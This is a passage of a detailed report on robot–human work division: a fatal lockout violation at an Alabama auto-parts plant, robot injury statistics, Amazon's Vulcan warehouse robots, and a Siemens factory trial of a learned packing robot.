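Wiping a dusty sensor sounds like such a job. Workers could reach some of Ajin's sensors from the front of a cell, where leaning in broke a light curtain that guarded the robot, so wiping those sensors might have met the exception. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from the front, and no light curtain guarded it. Whether the same thirty-second task met the exception could thus depend on where an engineer had mounted the sensor, and someone who wipes sensors every day could easily miss the difference.

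### Two minutes and a quota

At Ajin, workers could clear a fault faster by ignoring the procedure. The best evidence of the time saved comes from replacing worn welding tips, which operators also had to do inside the cells. One operator told the court that changing tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two without. Another, Amber Meadows, changed tips four or five times a day and spent about 30 seconds in the cell each time. Ajin's procedure required workers to enter through the rear gate, but Meadows used the front one whenever it was closer.

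Meadows told Bloomberg that the team had a quota of 420 dashboard frames a shift and seldom made more than 350. Elsea worked 12-hour shifts, so meeting the quota meant making a frame every 103 seconds. If the line stands still during lockout, the two extra minutes lose slightly more than one frame. An operator with five tip changes would lose ten minutes, or about six frames. Skipping lockout could therefore recover only part of the usual shortfall of 70 frames or more. But a worker at a stopped line could see the lost frame, and on almost every entry the danger was invisible.

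David Michaels, then head of OSHA, blamed pressure from further up the supply chain. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, he had warned Hyundai and Kia managers in 2015 that their production policies endangered suppliers' workers, and said production targets often required people to work six or seven days a week. Hyundai told Bloomberg it requires suppliers to comply with OSHA standards. No document shows that the group entered cell A900 because of a particular order or deadline.

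Ajin's procedure could also fail before its first step. A person had to clear the fault, but if Bloomberg's account is right, the people responsible for responding did not come. Operators then had to choose between waiting beside a stopped line and going in. Toyota kept its team leaders free so that someone could respond. The tasks that Bainbridge says automation leaves to people are usually hard, but this one was simple and dangerous only because of where it had to be done.

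### What the authorities punished

In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule and causing a worker's death. The court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and three years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. During probation Ajin had to follow a safety plan under an outside auditor, with weekly inspections and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

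The civil case took longer. OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties for Ajin in December 2016. In 2023, the judge upheld some of the contested items, reduced others and threw out the rest. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) reports a total of just over $1.3 million, including the items Ajin had stopped contesting. Ten penalties of $124,709 each, for entries into cells without lockout, made up most of that total. Two of the ten were for entries by Elsea.

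One rejected charge was that Ajin had failed to provide locks. About 22 of roughly 30 workers had told an inspector that they had none, but company records showed that some had signed for one. Meadows testified that a shortage had forced her to share a lock with a colleague. A shared lock cannot protect two people who are in different cells. The judge found the evidence too unclear to prove the charge.

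### Broken rules or a badly designed cell

The simplest reading is that people broke a clear rule. Ajin admitted in its plea that the machinery could not have started if people had followed the procedure. The line supervisor conceded at trial that a single lock on the open gate would have kept the arm still. He said he had gone in without one because he assumed the machine was locked out. Others may have thought the same, since a cell with several people in it, two of them supervisors, looks as if somebody has made it safe.

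An explanation of the accident has to look beyond Elsea, who had been in the job for about three months. In the 15 minutes before the accident, operators entered cells without lockout five times in front of a supervisor who did nothing. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's judge remarked that none of them hesitated or looked round to see who was watching. Management had known about the practice for at least 20 months. An email in October 2014 warned that some managers condoned it, another in November 2015 called it an ongoing issue that management had not addressed, and a third, six weeks before the accident, said that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule.

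The other reading is that the cell's design made the violation likely. Welding dust routinely fouled the sensors, at least one sensor was deep inside the cell, and people could walk in at the front while the robots still had power. The civil case did not test this argument, because the lockout charges were about whether people had used the lockout procedure.

A similar argument did come up over Ajin's press welders, which operators control with a foot pedal. Between 2012 and 2014, three operators hurt their hands by reaching in to remove a surplus nut and stepping on the pedal. A supervisor said they should have taken the part out first, and agreed that this made employees responsible for not getting injured. The judge rejected that defence. Employers have to guard such machines because tired or distracted people put their hands in the wrong place.

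The record, including the guilty plea, proves that Ajin broke the rules. That the cell was poorly designed is an inference, since no engineering study of it is public. Poor design would explain, as carelessness cannot, why so many people, including those paid to enforce the rule, ignored it within a quarter of an hour. But it doesn't excuse Ajin, whose managers knew that people were skipping the procedure and could have changed the cell as well as the discipline.

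Sometimes workers have no safe way to do a task. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the sentencing of Fabcon Precast, an Ohio company, over the death of a worker trapped by a mixer's discharge door. The mixer had a valve to release the air pressure that drove the door, but the valve's handle had broken off and nobody had replaced it. Ajin's workers, by contrast, had a usable procedure that took two minutes longer.

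### What each remedy would have changed

An interlock on every gate would stop the robots whenever somebody opened a gate. The judge's decision describes an interlock only at the rear gate of Ajin's cells, and the group went in at the front. A working interlock on the front gate would have disabled the robots more than a minute before Elsea entered. But it would have protected her only while the gate stayed open, because closing the gate allows a restart.

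A trapped key deals with that weakness. The key that opens the gate sits in the control panel, and a worker can take it out only by switching the robots off. The robots cannot start again until the key is back in the panel. With this system, nobody could have entered cell A900 while the robots were able to move. Each person would still need their own key, because otherwise the first to leave could restart the cell with the others inside. Of the remedies here, this one would have helped most at Ajin, because it works whether a sensor or a person restarted the robot, and because the quick way into the cell requires switching the robots off.

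Workers would not have had to enter to deal with a dirty sensor if Ajin had moved it to where they could reach it through a light curtain, or fitted a nozzle to blow the dust off. If a bolt had jammed, as Bloomberg reports often happened on that machine, someone would still have had to go in.

The last remedy is the reset rule, which requires someone to look into the cell before every restart. If a command from the panel started the robot, that look would presumably have prevented the accident, because several people were standing there. If a sensor signal started it, the look would have helped only if the control system had also ignored such signals from the time anyone entered until a person reset it.

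### How often robots kill or injure workers

Deaths like Elsea's are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year, compared with roughly 5,000 deaths a year from all work injuries in the United States. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths.

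People were maintaining the robot in 24 of the 41 cases, or 59 percent. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. At least 29 percent of all the deaths happened during the kind of work Elsea was doing. Maintenance deaths rose from 42 percent of the total in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, but Layne cautions that the later records are more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

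The total is also uncertain. Layne believes the search missed some deaths, and NIOSH, the federal research institute where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The counts may differ because they used different definitions of a robot. Calculating the risk per worker would also require knowing how many people work near robots and for how long.

Mobile robots can also restart unexpectedly. Layne cites an investigation in Washington State into the death of a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

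Non-fatal accidents are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyzed the severe-injury reports that employers must send to OSHA and identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, resulting in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke legs and feet. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, since a system designed to detect a whole person may miss one.

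The largest set of cases comes from Ohio's state insurance system for injured workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims involving robots. In about 85 percent of them, the worker missed no more than a week of work. The robot was powered in at least 49 percent of the cases and unpowered in at least 19 percent. Lockout can't prevent many of the injuries involving unpowered robots, such as a back strained while lifting a robot part.

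Claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades, even as companies installed more robots. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed, but the study has no comparison group to separate their effect from that of other changes. Temporary-work agencies accounted for 114 of the claims, and in 98 of those the injured person was working in a factory. Elsea had also come to Ajin through a staffing agency.

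## Amazon's Vulcan: dividing warehouse items between robot and people

At Ajin, somebody had to enter the robots' cell whenever dust blocked a sensor. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan can handle many of its failures without such a visit. If an item does not fit on a shelf, the robot returns it to a queue and tries another. If the robot cannot find a safe way to take an item off a shelf, software passes the order to a person at a different station. People still have to pick up anything the robot drops.

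Vulcan comes in two versions, one that stows new stock and one that picks items for customers' orders. Both work on pods, fabric shelving units up to about 2.5 metres tall that low wheeled robots carry around the warehouse. Each side of a pod has rows of compartments, called bins, with elastic bands across the front to stop goods falling out.

In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) describe the stowing version, which they helped build at Amazon. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so engineers can't program a motion for each. People at Amazon stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The engineers aimed for a robot that could stow 80 percent of items, at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. They therefore planned from the start to leave a fifth of the items to people.

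### From the tote to the bin

Suppose a paperback arrives in a plastic tote with other goods. A worker called an inductor takes it out, looks for damage, and checks that it isn't something the robot is barred from handling, such as a liquid. The inductor then lays the book flat on a conveyor.

One inductor feeds three robot cells. If all three run at 224 items an hour, the robots' average in March 2025, the inductor has to supply 672 items an hour, or one every 5.4 seconds. At the target speed, it would be one every four seconds. Inspecting a book is quicker than checking a robot's plan, but the robots still set the pace at which the inductor approves items. Hudson and colleagues do not report how many damaged or unsuitable items get past this check.

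The conveyor takes the book to a wall of 32 slots, where it waits. Keeping a variety of items there makes it more likely that one will fit somewhere. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and models trained to detect the space behind the elastic bands estimate how much is free in each bin. Software then compares up to 32 items with up to 52 bins and chooses an item, a bin and a way to put the item in the bin. Some combinations are ruled out beforehand, such as a heavy item in a high bin.

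A small robot turns the book so that its title will face outwards, and the main arm grips it between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. Another robot hooks the elastic bands out of the way. If the bin already has a gap, the belts feed the book straight in (a direct insert). If not, the arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin and pushes the other goods aside (a bin sweep).

During a sweep, the robot uses force sensors and the position of the plank to measure how much space it has made. The cameras alone underestimate this space by 36 millimetres on average. After the robot has swept a bin, its later estimates for that bin are almost right on average, although single estimates are still typically off by about 30 millimetres.

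If the gap is narrower than the book, the robot does not try to insert it. The robot can also detect some failures during the insertion, because the belts stall or the paddles stay as far apart as the book is thick. In both cases it keeps the book and sends it back to the wall for another attempt, without anyone having to come.

### How the software chooses the next move

Hudson and colleagues give a formula for comparing possible moves by the speed the robot can expect to have reached after each one:

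E = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + t₀)

- E is the expected number of units stowed per hour after the next attempt.
- p is the probability that the attempt succeeds.
- N is the number of items the robot has already stowed in the current period.
- T is the time it has spent so far, in hours.
- t₁ and t₀ are the times the attempt takes if it succeeds and if it fails, also in hours.

Suppose a robot has stowed 56 items in 15 minutes, which is 224 an hour. If a direct insert then succeeds in 10.87 seconds, the robot has stowed 57 items in 910.87 seconds, or 225.3 an hour. If the attempt fails, the rate falls to 220.3. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives 0.9072 × 225.3 + 0.0928 × 220.3, or 224.8. The table shows the same calculation for a sweep, using average results from the warehouse.

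| | Direct insert | Bin sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Time if it succeeds | 10.87 s | 13.68 s |
| Average time if it fails | 15.1 s | 18.9 s |
| Rate after a success | 225.3 | 224.6 |
| Rate after a failure | 220.3 | 219.4 |
| Expected rate | 224.8 | 222.9 |

The direct insert raises the expected rate. The average sweep lowers it, but the robot still has a reason to sweep once the easy gaps are gone, because the alternative is to send the pod away, and waiting six seconds for the next one would lower the rate to 222.5. This one-step comparison leaves out the new gaps that the next pod would bring, so the choice is close and depends on the particular bin.

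Amazon's engineers estimated the probabilities and times with models trained on earlier stows. In a test at a single cell, this method produced 326 units an hour, compared with 308 for a simpler rule that favoured whichever type of move had succeeded most often. To collect training data, the engineers accept some extra risk by having the software relax its clearances or pick a move at random in up to 5 percent of cases.

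The formula includes success and time but has no separate term for an item that somebody must pick up. An item on the floor counts as a failure, just like one still in the gripper, and can score slightly better. Direct inserts that ended in a defect, such as a drop, took 10.17 seconds on average, while those in which the robot kept the item took 18.24 seconds because the robot had to take it back. In the example, the rate would be 221.5 after the defect and 219.6 after the recovery.

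Including the time people spend fixing defects could change which moves look worthwhile. Hudson and colleagues do not report how long a fix takes. If it takes someone two minutes, and a person's time counts the same as a robot's, the average direct insert would take 15.6 seconds in total instead of 11.3. The average sweep would take 27 seconds instead of 15.4, a larger increase because sweeps cause defects more than twice as often.

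*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), on robots that pick items from totes, distinguishes between failed picks that the formula treats alike. A failure matters little if the item stays in the tote undamaged, because the robot can try again. But an item that falls may have to be removed by a person, or may get in the way of nearby robots.

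### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 consecutive stow attempts in a working warehouse. The robots made these attempts with the simpler rule.

| Outcome | Share | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.86% | Nothing |
| Not stowed, but the robot kept the item | 9.31% | The robot returns it for another attempt |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% | A person picks it up |
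| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | Somebody should correct it |
| An item was damaged | 0.24% | A person deals with it |

The robots recovered from about two thirds of their failures by themselves. The last three rows are the defects, which add up to 4.83 percent. At 224 successful stows an hour, that means about 10 drops an hour for each robot, or nearly 200 in a 20-hour day.

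Many drops begin like the harmless failures, with too little space or an item that catches on something, but the robot does not detect the problem in time. In one case a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid out. Because the toy was soft, it pushed back too weakly for the force sensors to register the problem. Very thin items cause similar trouble because the gripper can't easily measure whether it has let go of them. Hudson and colleagues think the robot will need to use vision as well as force sensing during the insertion.

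More than a quarter of the damage came from falls. Another 14 percent came from inserting books, whose pages can fold back against a neighbouring item. About 10 percent happened because the gripper squeezed every item with the same 80 newtons of force, which crushed some light boxes. Engineers could fix that fairly easily by adjusting the grip to the item's weight. Damage to books is harder to prevent, because a very small overlap is enough to bend a page.

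People working on the same floor in March 2025 stowed 243 units an hour, 19 more than the robots. The people's speed varied more, because a person can put away a handful of small items quickly but slows down for large ones, low bins and anything that needs a stepladder.

### The elastic-band fault

The band robot failed to clear the elastic bands completely in 4.8 percent of stows. A band left across the opening can catch an item and fling it back out when the gripper releases it. The system can detect a band in the way, but the robot still tries to insert the item. It has already spent most of the cycle fetching the item, so the attempt adds only one to four seconds, and 60 percent of these stows succeed.

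That is sensible judged by speed alone, but the fault caused 19 percent of all drops. In 100,000 attempts, about 716 of the 4,800 stows with a band in the way ended in a drop, or roughly one in seven, compared with about one in 31 of the other stows.

If the robot gave up every time, it would lose about 2,880 successful stows and avoid up to 716 drops, or about four stows lost for each drop avoided. Each abandoned stow would waste about 18 seconds, so avoiding one drop would take a little over a minute of the robot's time. A person probably needs longer than that to find an item on the floor, check it and put it back into the system, especially if they first have to stop a machine. By this rough calculation, the robot should already be giving up.

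Hudson and colleagues accept that the behaviour has to change as Amazon installs more robots, and they are developing a model to predict when to abort. A good model would be better than always aborting, because the robots would still complete most of the stows that can succeed. The present rule causes little trouble while there are few robots. One robot would drop about 37 items a day because of the bands, and someone nearby can pick those up between other jobs, but a hundred robots would drop about 3,700.

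### Picking one particular item

The stowing robot can choose any waiting item that fits, but the picking robot has to take the exact item a customer ordered out of whichever bin holds it. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues, 2025) describes a station that handled more than 12,000 requests in a working warehouse between October 2024 and March 2025, running for about six hours each weekday.

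Much of the sorting of items between robot and people happens before a pod reaches the station. Amazon's warehouses already have camera towers that photograph the bins to keep track of stock. Software uses these photographs to judge whether it can identify an item, whether anything blocks it, whether there is room to move it out, and whether a suction cup could hold it. Items that pass all four tests are eligible for the robot, and requests for the rest go to people.

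At the station, the robot opens the bands and takes a closer look with a depth camera. It may then refuse an item that passed the first check. Park and colleagues give the results for January to March 2025:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 |
| System failure | 41 |
| No plan for opening the bands | 24 |
| Bands did not open | 93 |
| No plan for taking out the item | 1,246 |
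| Extraction attempted | 5,157 |
| Extraction succeeded | 4,690 |

The robot succeeded in 90.9 percent of the extractions it attempted, but it completed only 71.5 percent of the requests it received. It skipped 19.4 percent because it had no plan for them, and it failed at others. Both success rates exclude requests already ruled out using the photographs. The system's design allows up to 80 percent of customers' requests to go to the robot. If the filter passed that many and the robot still completed 71.5 percent of them, it would complete about 57 percent of all requests.

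The robot most often refused a request because it could not grip the item without a collision, which happened in 8 percent of all requests. In another 7 percent the item lay under or behind others, and in 3 percent the software could not identify the right item with enough confidence. Without the filter, the robot had failed to find a plan for more than 60 percent of requests. The photographs therefore prevented most of the wasted visits, but the robot still refused about one request in five.

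The robot also corrects some of its mistakes during a pick. Its camera tracks the items ten times a second, so if the suction cup loses its hold, the robot can find the item in its new position and try again. The engineers limited it to three more attempts so that it wouldn't spend too long on items it had little chance of picking up. These corrections raised the success rate from 86 to 91 percent. If the camera shows a neighbouring item about to come out as well, the robot stops and pushes both back.

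About two thirds of the failed extractions left the item in the bin, and a quarter brought out more than one item. Early versions had dropped things on the floor more often, so the engineers added a conveyor that rises to just below the bin to catch whatever comes out. Only 20 items, or 0.4 percent of attempts, landed outside it. This rate can't be fairly compared with the 3.77 percent of stows that ended in a drop, because picking and stowing are different tasks. Unlike better sensing, the conveyor works even when the robot has not detected its mistake, but somebody still has to return any extra items to their bins.

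### The cost of handing an item back

When the picking robot finds no plan, it cancels the pick and releases the pod without waiting for help. Software then assigns the request to a manual station, and a wheeled robot takes the pod there. The person sees the bin and picks the item as they would for any other order. Park and colleagues describe no message explaining why the robot canceled the pick, and the picker has little need for one. The handover also avoids the danger that killed Elsea, because it requires no restart.

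When a pod visits Vulcan and leaves without the item, Amazon's wheeled robots travel farther for each item picked. Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023), in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, explain that Amazon judges its pod system mainly by this distance. Picking more items on each trip is one way to shorten it. A new algorithm cut the distance by 62 percent, which let Amazon use 31 percent fewer wheeled robots and saved half a billion dollars.

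In the three months that Park and colleagues analysed, 1,871 requests did not end in a successful pick, or two for every five that did. Some of these requests may not have caused an extra trip, because Amazon's software revises its plan every minute and a manual station may need something else from the same pod anyway. Park and colleagues warn that extra trips could cause congestion, but they do not measure the added distance or delay.

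Refusing an item early is much less wasteful than refusing it at the station. If the software rejects an item from a photograph, the pod can go directly to a person. If the software is wrong, the only loss is that a person does a pick the robot could have done. A refusal at the station also wastes a pod movement. A stricter filter would therefore save travel but give people more work. Park and colleagues plan to relax the filter as the robot improves.

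An item that falls on the floor where the wheeled robots drive can disrupt work more than any refusal. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon's robotics division found that employees may have to close off a much larger area before they can safely walk in to recover a fallen product or a broken robot, according to BTW Media. The closure can block busy routes and leave stations idle, so entering safely reduces production, as at Ajin. Amazon can sometimes solve the problem by remote control. Fortune (2024) says reporters visiting one of its warehouses watched a worker use a joystick to steer a malfunctioning wheeled robot. Other companies put such helpers in a different building.

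Neither Vulcan paper reports how often people had to clear a jam, restart part of the system or move an arm out of the way. Hudson and colleagues mention all three as interruptions the stowing system has to avoid. They counted what happened to the items, so a jam that stopped a cell for ten minutes would not appear in their table of outcomes.

### Deployment by late 2026

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but most of them carry things. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica that the company had only thousands of robot arms that grasp products or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Dresser expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Huxiu also reported that Amazon told investors it would more than double its number of robot arms during 2026.

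Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the products the company offers. That is close to the 80 percent target, but Vulcan's share of the work may be different, since a warehouse may stow one product thousands of times and another once. The success rates in the two papers date from early 2025, and the robots have probably improved since then.

Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, though it kept the underlying technology, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). Amazon has continued to invest, and in June 2026 it unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, as part of a €10 billion programme for its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*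 (2026).

### What the division of work does to people

The clearest benefit to workers is physical. Amazon gives Vulcan the bins near the top and bottom of the pods, which spares people some bending and stretching, according to The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch*. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would no longer need stepladders and would work 4.5 percent faster, raising their average from 243 units an hour to about 254. Neither paper measures injuries or strain.

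The items left to people may also become more awkward. The picking robot leaves people whatever is hidden, wedged in or hard to tell apart, much as Bainbridge described designers leaving operators the tasks the designers could not automate. If Amazon judged pickers by a speed based on the old mix of items, they would seem slower. Park and colleagues do not report whether human picking speeds changed. In stowing, the inductor doesn't climb but has to keep three machines supplied. BTW Media similarly argues that robots remove walking and lifting but may increase the pace at the stations where people remain. It also notes that Amazon's safety comparisons between robotic and other warehouses are observational, so they can't show that the robots caused the difference.

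Evidence about jobs comes mostly from Amazon and its staff. Aaron Parness, who leads the team behind Vulcan, expects the robots to create skilled jobs in maintenance and operation, and does not believe in "100% automation", according to Barchart. Amazon quotes an employee who moved into a more technical role and has seen co-workers do the same. But when a senior manager at a warehouse in Tracy, California, was asked whether robots could eventually replace jobs there, including the manager's own, the manager answered "Who knows?", according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). None of these accounts shows how many people changed roles or how many pod-loading jobs disappeared.

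The stowing figures allow a rough estimate of the labour the robots save. Three robots at 224 units an hour do the work of about 2.8 human stowers. They need one inductor and produce about 38 defects an hour. If each defect again takes someone two minutes, that adds the work of about 1.3 people, for a total of 2.3. The three robots would then save only about half a job, not counting maintenance. Halving the defects would reduce the total to 1.6 people, so reducing defects could save more labour than making the robots faster.

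## A learned packing robot in a Siemens factory

Amazon's Vulcan can reject an item because its software looks for a workable move before the arm starts. Siemens tested a packing robot without this step at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. A trained model turned camera images directly into arm movements, and it kept producing movements whether or not the robot was making progress.

Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe the project, which they carried out for Siemens, in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. The robot had to take a transparent plastic bag from a pile and put it into a cardboard box that already held a product. Each bag contained a manual and a connector cable. The box had to close flat, so the bag had to go into the remaining space, with nothing lying on top of the product.

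### How the model turns images into motion

The robot ran on a learned policy, a model trained on data to turn sensor readings directly into robot movements. Siemens started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model made by the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The engineers then trained it further on demonstrations, recordings of a person steering the arms through the task.

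*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a successor to π0.5 works. The model receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". One part, first trained on images and text, processes these inputs and outputs the next sub-task, such as picking up the cup. Another part, the action expert, produces an action chunk, a short series of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model produces another from new images.

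The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. During training, software mixes a demonstrated motion with random noise:

x = η × a + (1 − η) × ω

Here a is the demonstrated motion, ω is the noise, and η runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the pure demonstration. The model receives the mixture x and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the demonstration. If the person moved the gripper 10 millimetres and the noise is 2, the halfway mixture is 6 and the model should predict 8. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the model starts from pure noise and corrects it in small steps until it has a usable motion.

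### Why it does not give up

This procedure always ends in some motion, whatever the noise and the images. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that the training data also never give the model an example of holding still, because each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the person has completed the task. Some developers even delete the moments in which the robot paused.

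Jang and colleagues gave six such models, including π0.5, an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, running each from 200 starting arrangements. The arm moved every time, and five of the six models completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94 percent of attempts. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. After training on examples of holding still, one model no longer completed tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but the arm did not reliably stay in place, and the model still started on impossible requests.

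A factory robot with a single job will rarely lack an instruction, but its camera can fail. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the model π0.5 in simulation with a wrist camera stuck on an old image. The robot never succeeded, and in 42.7 percent of attempts it pushed some other object more than 2 centimetres, compared with 2 percent when the camera worked. With a black image, that happened in 5.3 percent of attempts, although the robot still failed most of them. On a real arm, the model failed all ten attempts with each kind of wrist-camera fault.

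Something outside the motion model therefore has to stop it. In Siemens's final tests, this was a one-minute time limit per bag. Engineers can also add software that estimates a model's uncertainty.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inserts and solders motor cables at a factory in Pohang, South Korea. The factory belongs to the researchers' employer, the robot maker Neuromeka. A conventional program runs the sequence and uses learned models only for the steps that vary. With each movement, the insertion model outputs a probability that the cable is in place. Once that probability is high enough, the program ends the insertion and goes on to the next step. If a force sensor detects a stuck cable, the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again.

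In just over five hours, 322 of 324 operations succeeded. In both failures, the cable snapped into its hole and vibrated, and the program moved on when the cable was momentarily fully inserted. The cable then settled only partly in. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. The stopping point therefore introduced a new error, stopping too early, but this was much rarer than the failures at Erlangen. The tasks differ too much for the comparison to show which design is better.

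### Making the task harder in rounds

The Erlangen robot had two arms, with a camera on each wrist and another on the frame. Engineers installed extra lights and fixed the box and the bin in place so that the scene would vary less. An operator steered the arms with a virtual-reality headset's tracking system. In about 900 demonstrations at a laboratory copy of the cell, the engineers settled on a method. One arm grips an empty part of a bag, lifts the bag so that the contents slide down, and puts it in the box. The other arm pushes in whatever sticks out and presses the bag flat.

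The engineers then had about two weeks on the factory floor. They began with three simplifications: the contents of each bag lay at one end, an arm could grasp every bag without moving it first, and the bin held fewer bags. They removed these simplifications as the robot improved.

| Stage | Conditions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | All three simplifications | 693 |
| Round 2 | Some bags need moving before the grasp | 199 |
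| Round 3 | No simplifications | 1,401 |
| Between rounds | Recovering from failures | 242 |
| Total | | 2,535 |

The demonstrations total about 10 hours, or an average of 14 seconds each. After each round, the engineers retrained the original π0.5 on all the data they had collected so far. The robot had to succeed in at least 70 percent of test attempts before they started the next round and made the task harder. Passing did not mean the robot was ready for production, since it could still fail three times in ten.

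### Thirty bags at a time

For the final evaluation, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags, one bag per attempt, in each of three trials. One trial kept the simplification that the contents lay at one end. The other two had no simplifications, and Zhu and colleagues sorted the failed attempts in those two by type of error.

| Error | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% |
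| Several bags grasped at once | 23% |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one attempt could include several errors. Some shares also rest on very few attempts. Incomplete insertions made up 23 percent of failures in one trial and 7.7 percent in the other, a difference that as few as two attempts could produce. Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates did not meet expectations, but they do not report the rates.

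Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view. Small parts lay hidden under the manual, the edges of transparent bags were hard to tell apart, and the wrist camera's steep view into the box was largely blocked. More demonstrations would not necessarily help with a cable hidden from every camera. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the camera on the other arm for an additional view. There were also mechanical problems. For example, the hook on a cable's plug caught on the manual, and the arm could not push it down.

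### Judgment that no handover rule covers

The robot worked alone during each attempt, but its performance depended on several human decisions that nobody had specified as part of its operation.

A person packing these boxes would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. The engineers dropped both motions because operators could not steer the robot through them consistently, and because repeated shaking is hard for a model that has no memory of what it just did. So the robot learned a way of packing that people could teach through a headset, which may not be the best way to pack. Leaving out the shaking may have contributed to the most common failure, contents left on top, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

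People also reviewed every demonstration and discarded the faulty ones, which made up less than 5 percent of the data. In doing so, they decided what counted as correct work. If a reviewer keeps a demonstration with a slightly crooked insertion, for example, the robot is trained to imitate it.

Removing the bag after each attempt probably hid the most work. The bag came out whether or not the robot had succeeded, so each attempt started with nothing left over from the last. Zhu and colleagues do not say who removed it. In production, a failed attempt could leave two bags in the box or a cable lying across the product. Somebody would have to notice this before the box closed, clear it up and decide whether the robot could carry on. The one-minute limit wouldn't catch a box packed wrongly in 20 seconds. The trials also left out the time this work would take, which could matter as much as it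 does for the items that Vulcan drops.

### Turning a correction into training data

Next time, Zhu and colleagues would like a person to be able to interrupt the robot during tests and take control. At Erlangen, operators had to steer the robot into a failure themselves before they could demonstrate a recovery, and these staged failures may not match the real ones. For instance, an operator staging a double grasp might have the robot hold two bags neatly side by side, while the model might grip one bag and drag another along by its corner.

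The idea of learning from a robot's own mistakes goes back to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. When a robot learns by imitation, a small mistake can take it to a position that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one. To address this, DAgger repeats a cycle in which the trained model runs, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the model trains again on the old and new data together.

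Human experts find it hard to give the right action when they are not in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) note in *HG-DAgger* that asking them to do so can be unsafe, and that the machine seems to lag behind the expert's commands, which makes the data worse. In their method, the person watches and takes over the steering when necessary. The method outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation in tests on automated driving.

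A correction on a robot arm now typically works like this:

1. The model controls the robot while a person watches.
2. The person takes over, for example by holding down a trigger on a hand controller.
3. The person steers the robot through the difficulty while a computer records the images and movements.
4. The person releases the trigger, and the model continues from there.
5. Engineers later train the model on the corrections together with the original demonstrations, so that it keeps its earlier skills.

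When a person takes over from the robot, a mismatch between their positions can cause an abrupt jump, according to *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose software lines up the hand controller with the gripper's current position when the person presses the trigger, so the arm starts from where it is.

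A few corrections can be enough for a narrow task. Kim and colleagues added 19 corrections, totaling 54 seconds, to the motor robot's training data.

### Box folding at a factory

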